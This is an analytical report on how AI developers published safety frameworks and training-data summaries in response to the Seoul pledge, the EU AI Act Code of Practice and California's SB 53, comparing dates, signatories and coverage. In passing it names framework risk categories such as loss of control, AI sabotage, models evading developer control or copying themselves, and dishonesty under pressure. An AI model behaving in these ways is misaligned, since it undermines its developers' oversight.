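METR lists a draft framework from xAI dated ten days after the deadline, which xAI had replaced with a final version by December 2025. IBM, Samsung and Naver had published frameworks by March, though they may have done so before the summit. No other company had joined them by December 2025, when METR's updated comparison listed the same twelve companies as in March.

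Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, a quarter of the original signatories, therefore appear on neither list. During those nine months, the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect and California enacted SB 53, but METR's list gained no new companies. Some of the missing companies may fall outside those laws. Companies that had not published a framework also had no new deadline after the summit.

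Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. By December, METR was citing version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. METR also found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework and conditions for halting development in Nvidia's, neither of which it had recorded in March. The summit deadline seems to have affected whether a company published a first framework more than how it revised one.

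Later revisions also removed promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. In March 2025, METR had reported that all four had conditions for halting development. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they explained why, but it also committed them not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Dropping a pause altogether is therefore hard to reconcile with the pledge.

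Other changes broadened the frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control.

### Bletchley: a smaller request, a fuller response

The British government had tried something similar before the first summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. That September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to outline their safety policies. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit.

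The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including security, model testing, labelling of AI-generated content and vulnerability reporting. Only one, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled a safety framework. Under it, developers would decide in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause.

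The government's announcement names six companies, but its table of policies adds a seventh, Inflection. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also counts seven. According to the essay *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, the government sent its request to these same seven, so every company it asked had replied. The essay rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers well above Google DeepMind's and Meta's.

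The full response is less impressive because companies could describe what they already did, and the government noted that several were already putting capability scaling into practice. A minister had also asked a small group of companies directly, shortly before an event where a missing answer would have been easy to notice. Concern for their reputations explains the timing well, though the companies may also have hoped that openness would make regulation less likely.

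All seven companies signed again in Seoul, and all but Inflection had frameworks by March 2025. Of the nine Seoul signatories that had not taken part before Bletchley, only Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI were on METR's list by then. Counting IBM's and Samsung's documents would raise that total from four to six. Companies with a record of publishing safety policies were more likely to keep the Seoul promise, which again suggests that part of the pledge's apparent effect comes from who signed it.

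Even so, the later deadline seems to have had some further effect. In October 2023, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft outlined their policies in their answers for the Bletchley summit. They published their first safety frameworks only in February 2025, after the Seoul pledge had set a date for that specific kind of document.

### New Delhi: pledges on other subjects

Developers made new promises at the India summit in February 2026, but none concerned severe risks. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* dates the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to 19 February and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI among the companies that made them.

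AI companies made two voluntary commitments at India's AI Impact Summit, and neither required a safety framework. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice, so as to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to test models across languages and cultural settings. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these safety commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that safety was not a core theme of the summit, although it had been at Bletchley.

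Because the summits changed subject, counting the documents published around each one can overstate the summits' influence. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a revision from February, the month of the New Delhi summit, but that summit asked for no such document. The revision came a year after the first version and less than two months after SB 53's yearly review duty began, and either is a better explanation for its timing.

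### The Paris Call: severe risks, but no dates

In November 2026 a group of governments and companies returned to severe risks. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French presidency on 9 November, cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to:

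- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk
- put in place ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use

Governments, researchers and developers also plan a common framework for evaluating models, a standard format for publishing results and better sharing of information about serious incidents. None of these commitments has a deadline. The promise on outside testing covers only what is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could argue that it already complies.

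The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories on the day of signing and left the declaration open to others. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, and had nine companies, without Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

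Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the only original Seoul signatories that also signed the Paris Call. Mistral signed even though METR had found no safety framework from it ten months after the Seoul deadline. Because the Seoul pledge had a known deadline, the Midas Project could grade it within days, but the Paris Call has no comparable date for judging whether a signatory is late.

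## What did developers do as the EU's rules took effect in August 2025?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. In the three weeks before that date, most leading Western developers promised to follow the Code of Practice. Several of them then released new models without publishing a proper summary of the training data, although the Act already required one.

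### A late Code and a fixed date

According to Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, the Code was due on 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, which left developers 23 days instead of three months to study the final text before the rules took effect. The Commission then published its guidelines on the scope of the rules on 18 July and its template for the training-data summary on 24 July (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2025), nine days before the summaries became compulsory.

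The large developers already knew much of what was coming. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants and three rounds of consultation from July 2024 onwards, and OpenAI took part in the drafting.

Some companies wanted more time. ChannelNews' *Meta Snubs EU AI Code, Microsoft Set to Sign* names Mistral among 45 European firms that had asked for a two-year pause. Jackson reports that the EU also rejected a similar request from a group representing Apple, Google and Meta.

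On 17 July the AI Office invited providers to sign the code of practice and announced that it would list the signatories on 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). There was no deadline, but the Commission's *General FAQ* asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. The signatures were therefore bound to fall within about two weeks, whatever the signatories' motives. The order of the announcements and the reasons the companies gave are better evidence of those motives.

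| Developer | Date of announcement (2025) | Position | Status on 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | By 11 July | Will sign | Signed |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Will sign if the AI Board approves the text | Signed |
| Microsoft | 18 July | "Likely" to sign | Signed |
| Meta | 18 July | Refuses | Not signed |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Will sign | Signed |
| Google | 30 July | Will sign, with objections | Signed |
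| xAI | By 31 July | Will sign the safety chapter | Signed that chapter only |

Amazon declined to comment about a week before the effective date (Kroet and Hess, *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?*), but it was among the 26 or so first signatories of the EU's AI Code reported on 1 August (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

### The reasons they gave

Mistral committed to the code of practice first and OpenAI second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral had wanted the whole AI Act paused, so it probably signed early more for certainty or regulators' goodwill than out of enthusiasm for the rules.

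In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI said that it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI also had commercial plans in Europe, and its *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* combined the announcement about the Code with a campaign for data centres, education projects and government partnerships. OpenAI added that the Code reinforced its existing practices, such as publishing system cards and its Preparedness Framework. It later advertised that it had been the first US company to sign, which suggests that it also saw a benefit to its reputation.

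Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company still had to read the documents but wanted to be supportive. He said it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

According to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic announced its decision on 21 July. It said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported. It also said the safety frameworks required by the Code built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, signing would have required fewer changes from Anthropic than from a company without such a policy.

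Google waited until 30 July to say it would sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Google probably expected some practical benefit from signing, since it published these objections at the same time.

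### What a signature was worth

The Commission would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code. Signatories were less likely to face the extra requests for information and model access that the Commission had warned other companies about. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

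The Commission made it even easier to sign early. It promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. It gave cybersecurity measures as an example of work that might take time. Signatories could also withdraw at any time.

In July 2025, a developer could therefore reduce its legal risk immediately and do some of the work later. This fits the legal-certainty explanation well. The Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had predicted that companies would comply for this reason.

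Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of AI ethics, told Kroet and Hess that signing the Code was "just a formality", because companies that refused would still have to follow the Act and would need to read the Code to understand it. She is right about the legal duties, but she leaves out the lighter scrutiny that signatories could expect.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta refused and xAI signed only in part, so companies did have a choice, even if the Commission had made signing more attractive.

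### Why xAI signed one chapter

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In a post quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI said it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions over-reach.

A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter but keeps them for the rest. xAI could therefore use the Code to show that it evaluates its models, reduces severe risks and reports incidents. It has to prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

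The safety chapter also called for work that xAI had already begun. The company had published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but had made no similar start on disclosing training data. Google's objections likewise concerned copyright, approvals and trade secrets, not having to assess catastrophic risks. Both companies seem to have found disclosure harder to accept than risk management.

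### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July. He said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared the 45 European firms' concern that over-reach would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

Kaplan's first complaint is compatible with the Commission's offer of the Code as a source of legal certainty. A company can be sure that the regulator will accept the Code and still be unsure what some of its measures require. If Meta thought the Code demanded more than the Act, it could reasonably prefer to defend its own reading of the law.

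Refusing to sign the Code did not exempt Meta from the Act. Meta has released many models with open weights, and the Act waives some documentation requirements for some open models. However, The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that models with systemic risk get no such relief, and that the copyright policy and training-data summary are compulsory in either case. Meta is therefore a useful comparison with the signatories, because it had the same duties but had not promised to follow the Code and could not count on the leniency that came with signing.

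### Did safety frameworks come to match the Code?

The Code's safety chapter names four risks. Safety frameworks commonly covered two of them, weapons and hacking, before the Code existed, so the other two, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are a better test of whether the Code changed the frameworks. If it did, signatories should have added those two more often than other developers did.

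Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks in August and September 2025, shortly after the rules took effect. By December, METR had listed harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) among the risks in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and loss of control among those in xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR's comparison of all twelve published frameworks weakens the impression that these two revisions were a response to the Code.

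| Group | Frameworks | List manipulation | List loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the safety chapter | 7 | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 2 (Google DeepMind, xAI) |
| Did not sign | 5 | 1 (Nvidia) | 1 (Naver) |

The signatories in this comparison are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's framework also covers advanced autonomy, and the framework from Magic, which did not sign, covers models that copy themselves. If both count as forms of loss of control, three of the seven signatories and two of the five other developers list that risk. The groups are tiny, but there is no sign that signing the Code made a developer more likely to list either risk.

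Five months after the Code came out, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public frameworks still had no separate category for manipulation or for loss of control, though both listed a related risk, AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's framework then covered neither manipulation nor loss of control, so on these two points it resembled those of several signatories.

Public frameworks may not show everything developers did to comply. The Code requires signatories to write a safety and security framework, and the AI Office has a procedure for receiving documents about models with systemic risk. A signatory could cover manipulation in the documents it sends to the office and leave its public policy unchanged. OpenAI, for example, later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties.

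The companies also influenced the Code. Anthropic thought that the Code built on its policy, and OpenAI said that its own practices had informed the drafting. Some overlap between the Code and developers' frameworks would therefore exist even if no developer had revised its framework after July 2025. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI gave a reason for its changes, so the evidence that the Code influenced them is limited to timing and subject matter. That evidence is stronger for Google DeepMind, because few other frameworks covered manipulation. xAI's framework replaced a draft that was five months older than the Code.

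### Did developers rush to release models in July?

Because of the grace period for older models, a developer with a model nearly ready in July 2025 could gain two more years to comply by launching it a few days early.

OpenAI apparently did not try to release GPT-5 early enough to get the extra time. The model came out on 7 August, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), and would have qualified if it had launched six days earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS also seem to have missed the cut-off, since AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a database kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists them among the models that already need a summary.

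xAI released Grok 4 in July, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted. That date fits a rush to beat the deadline, but it would fit an ordinary launch equally well. A few releases cannot settle whether the grace period had a small effect. GPT-5 is still good evidence against a large one, because it was OpenAI's most important launch of the year and came so soon after the cut-off.

The extra time may have mattered little for several reasons. GPT-5 may not have been ready. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that avoided the duties for one model would soon face them for the next. The AI Office had also promised leniency during the first year, and the law firm Bristows describes the office's flexible approach to signatories and to providers that were already training models and expected difficulties. With no fines until August 2026, a developer that launched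 in August 2025 was hardly worse off in practice than one that had launched in July.

### The training-data summaries

The summary is the best test of whether the effective date changed what developers did, because the Act requires them to publish it and few had published anything comparable before. Providers must post it on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model. According to Slaughter and May, it is due by the time the model goes on the EU market.

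The Commission's template is a six-page form covering the model and its provider, the sources of the data, and how the provider dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content. The provider does not have to give exact quantities. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the provider chooses one of three bands for text: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider is also asked to list the most heavily scraped website domains.

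#### The first months

By December 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google had released Gemini 3 and Mistral had released its 3-series. All three companies had signed the Code. Open Future, a think tank that works on access to data, found only short descriptions of the training data in the models' documentation. OpenAI's and Google's descriptions were much like those they had published for earlier models.

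A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched model pages, legal pages, technical reports and the web for public summaries of training content. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), reports none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four clearly labelled summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but did not mention the Act.

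The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only one of the four organizations with labelled summaries, Bria AI, as a signatory. So at this stage, signing the Code was a poor predictor of whether a developer would publish the summary.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points, grouped under transparency and usefulness. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. It was sparse and left out whole sections. In response to a question about data sources, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information.

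#### Why the large developers were late

The template for the summaries came out only nine days before the duty began, which could excuse a late summary for GPT-5. It is a weaker excuse for Gemini 3, released in November, or Mistral's models, released in December. Blankvoort and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January they were still working to understand the requirements. By then, much smaller organizations had filled in the template.

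Those organizations did have an easier task. Bria AI used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and open-source projects often choose to be open about their data. A large company that scrapes the web may reveal something useful to a rival or a copyright holder's lawyers by describing its data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) link the secrecy around training data to competition and liability, and suspect that large developers were taking advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

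Open Future gives a similar explanation. It says each company was delaying and waiting for another to publish the first full summary, and adds that the companies may not have wanted to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

Maynard, who collects the summaries in a database, is more charitable. He thinks most of the companies without a summary were relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That is a good reason for not having a summary of a model from early 2025, but it cannot explain why Mistral, which launched its 3-series in December 2025, still had no summary in his count in July 2026.

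#### The rush before August 2026

OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, listed no summaries in early June 2026. The summary that OpenAI (2026) published for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained the power to fine. It gives 11 December 2025 as the day the model went on the EU market, so the summary was probably between six and eight months late.

The date on a summary is when it was last updated, so the summary may have first appeared earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, but Maynard had already counted a summary for that model earlier that month. Either way, the summaries appeared shortly before the enforcement date and long after the effective date.

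Other developers followed a similar timetable. Maynard (2026) found xAI's first summary, for Grok 4.5, when searching again on 23 July. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, up from five in January (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Part of the increase comes from new models and better searching, since the researchers found some summaries only by accident. Still, several of the largest developers went from no summaries to at least one within a few months.

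Meta did no worse than the signatories. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image is dated 6 July 2026, one day before the model went on the EU market. For Muse Spark, launched on 8 April, the earliest summary with a date is a second version from 8 July. The first version must be older, so Meta was at most three months late and may have been on time. Meta's refusal to sign evidently did not stop it from meeting the duty to publish these summaries, and the approaching fines gave it the same reason to act as other developers.

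#### What the summaries contained

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Many providers said they used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included.

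A low grade does not prove a breach of the Act, because the scoring method counts the template's optional questions as compulsory to reward providers that go beyond the minimum. The missing domains are a more serious problem, because copyright holders can do little with a summary that omits them.

The lab later gave the summaries for Meta's Muse models and most of Anthropic's Claude models a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's summaries received a C+ and a D+. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Code and Meta had not, but the signatories' summaries were not noticeably more informative than Meta's.

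The lab has since raised its count to 80 summaries and believes that 46 more are missing. Those numbers do not give a compliance rate because some of the published summaries, such as Microsoft's for Phi-1 and other old models, were not due until 2027. Some summaries may also be missing because of disagreement over what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if it is only a modified version of Luna. More than a year after the effective date, the lab still listed the summaries for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-OSS as missing.

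## What did state laws in the United States make developers publish?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and his office described it as "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" (Morrison Foerster, 2025). By the time the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic and xAI had each published a framework to comply with it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon began 2026 with frameworks they had written earlier.

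### The documents and their dates

| Developer | Latest framework on 1 January 2026 | Next framework or revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Voluntary policy revised in February 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | Revision effective 30 June 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
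| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Revision, February 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 3 February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, about 9 February 2025 | None known |

A developer that published nothing new was not necessarily in breach, because its existing framework may already have covered the ten required topics.

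Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before California's AI safety law took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The framework also defines tiers of model capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this evolved from practices it had followed for years, so the law probably changed the legal status of those practices more than their substance.

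xAI updated its framework two days before the effective date. xAI (2025) declares near the start that the framework complies with SB 53, and copies the statute's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, where a frontier model materially contributed in one of several listed ways.

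The December framework also contains two numerical limits. Before release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also meet a lenient limit on dishonesty, giving dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

If the two documents had been equally likely to appear on any day from the signing to the effective date, the chance of both appearing in the last 15 days would have been only about 2.5%. The timing matters less here than usual because both companies named the law they were complying with.

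The same xAI file includes a disclosure about training data under another California law, AB 2013. xAI gives the month it began training each Grok model and puts the size of its datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". It describes the sources only in broad terms, such as public internet data and data from users. xAI published this disclosure about seven months before Maynard found the company's first training-data summary under the EU AI Act.

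Microsoft gave the clearest account of why it revised its framework. In the change log of its February 2026 version, it cites the EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the three risks in the 2025 version (CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy) and brought the framework's scope and update schedule into line with the laws. If SB 53 already applied to Microsoft's own models, some of this work came a month or more after the law took effect.

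Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's revision on 8 April, together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. The model's launch best explains the date, but some passages in the revision closely follow SB 53. Meta plans to give authorities summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, as the statute requires of large developers. It was also developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. The same phrase appears in the whistleblower rules that Kodama and Chen quote from SB 53.

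Google had published version 3.0 of its framework a week before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said that the new version covered more risks and refined how Google assesses them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the changes made the following April. Google added a section on governance, which is one of SB 53's ten topics. It also strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, both of which the EU Code requires signatories to defend against. Either SB 53 or the EU Code could therefore have influenced the revision.

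Google does not appear to have published a separate document for California. However, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's announcement about SB 53 in a footnote, so Google's staff evidently looked at how a rival complied.

Amazon seems to have published nothing new for SB 53. It linked its existing framework to the Seoul commitments. In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, Amazon says it uses that framework to classify the risks of its Nova models.

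### Which developers did the law cover?

Amazon may not have had to publish anything, because it is unclear whether any of its models passed SB 53's compute threshold. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not Amazon.

Brookings also claims that no current model reaches the threshold, which would mean the law covers only companies that have started to train a larger one. The United States Studies Centre counts three models above the threshold, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The Centre's count is more plausible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published frameworks to comply with the law.

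Outsiders have to estimate the other companies' training compute, so a missing document is weak evidence of non-compliance. The uncertainty also makes it hard to compare developers the law covers with those it does not. If the law did not cover Amazon, Amazon's inactivity supports the view that the legal duty led the others to publish, but if it did, Amazon may have decided that its existing framework was enough.

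### What OpenAI relied on before May 2026

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework 147 days after SB 53 took effect. Until then, the company seems to have relied on its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

The best evidence of what OpenAI used as its framework under SB 53 comes from a dispute in February 2026, when the watchdog The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for this model. OpenAI disputed the allegation and, according to Nolan (2026), said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. The two sides were arguing about the wording of a voluntary policy, which suggests that the policy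 was serving as OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

In the new document, OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. The Preparedness Framework was therefore probably enforceable in California for about five months, until OpenAI moved its legal commitments to the FGF.

### Two documents, one of them enforceable

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their voluntary policy. Anthropic announced this split in December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) separated its documents in a similar way five months later and called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

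| | Anthropic: legal | Anthropic: voluntary | OpenAI: legal | OpenAI: voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
| Main risks | CBRN, cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control | In December 2025: CBRN and AI that speeds up AI research | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | In December 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
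| Thresholds | Tiers of capability | Capability thresholds | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Capability levels such as "High" |
| Changes | Anthropic, which must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Anthropic, with no such duty under SB 53 | OpenAI, with the same duty as Anthropic | OpenAI, with no such duty under SB 53 |
| Penalty in California for not following it | Up to $1 million per violation | None directly | Up to $1 million per violation | None directly since May 2026 |

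#### Risks and thresholds

OpenAI's legal document bases its thresholds on what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. For cyberattacks, the third tier includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

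OpenAI does not attach a particular safeguard to each tier. Staff consider all the evidence about whether a model has reached a tier and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. A regulator could check whether OpenAI followed this procedure, but would find it harder to prove that its conclusion was wrong.

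The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

#### Who can change them

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company's safety advisers, security chief, lawyers and executives can propose them. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU. OpenAI does not state that either body can veto them.

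The company must also record material changes and its reasons in a public log within 30 days. This matches SB 53 and makes it difficult to weaken the legal document unnoticed. OpenAI has no such legal duty to explain itself when it revises the Preparedness Framework, although it promised in Seoul to publish its reasons for changing its approach.

Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would ensure developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection covers commitments in the compliance framework but not those that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic revised two months later.

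#### Why a company might want two

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 binds a company to whatever it publishes but sets no standards for the content. A precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one. A company can keep an ambitious promise public by putting it in a second document, where breaking it would not lead to a penalty.

The wording of OpenAI's legal document fits this explanation. The company "may" seek input from external experts, and that input "may include" independent evaluators, so the promise would be hard to break. The February complaint had also shown OpenAI the danger of ambiguous promises in a legally binding document. The new framework's tiers do not automatically require safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability, so a similar complaint would now be harder to make. OpenAI has not said that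 the complaint influenced the document.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI notes that its voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on a compute threshold. The policy can therefore apply to a model that took little compute to train but turned out to be dangerous. A company may also be more willing to try a strict new rule if it can correct a mistake without breaking the law. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, developers would probably make fewer of them.

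The separation is not complete. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company approves deployments, and a prosecutor could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy might still break the law. A court would have to decide whether either argument holds.

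Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each seem to use a single public framework, which could expose them to more liability. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. If SB 53 covers Microsoft, California could seek a penalty if the company broke that promise. Anthropic or OpenAI could face a penalty for breaking the same promise only if the company had put it in its separate legal document.

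### Harmful manipulation and the two sets of rules

OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, but its voluntary Preparedness Framework had no such category when METR compared frameworks in December 2025. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics noted OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework "last April". METR's comparison implies that this was April 2025 or earlier. There is no sign that OpenAI has since restored it.

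The legal document covers manipulation more broadly than the policy that OpenAI calls the document's foundation. The difference is small in practice, because OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with these risks better than testing it beforehand.

Whether a framework covers manipulation helps show which law influenced it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control but does not mention manipulation, while the EU Code covers both. A framework written only for California would therefore need to address loss of control but could leave out manipulation.

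| Framework | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Had the developer signed the Code's safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Yes | Not in the company's summary | Yes |
| xAI, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Not among its three main risks | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
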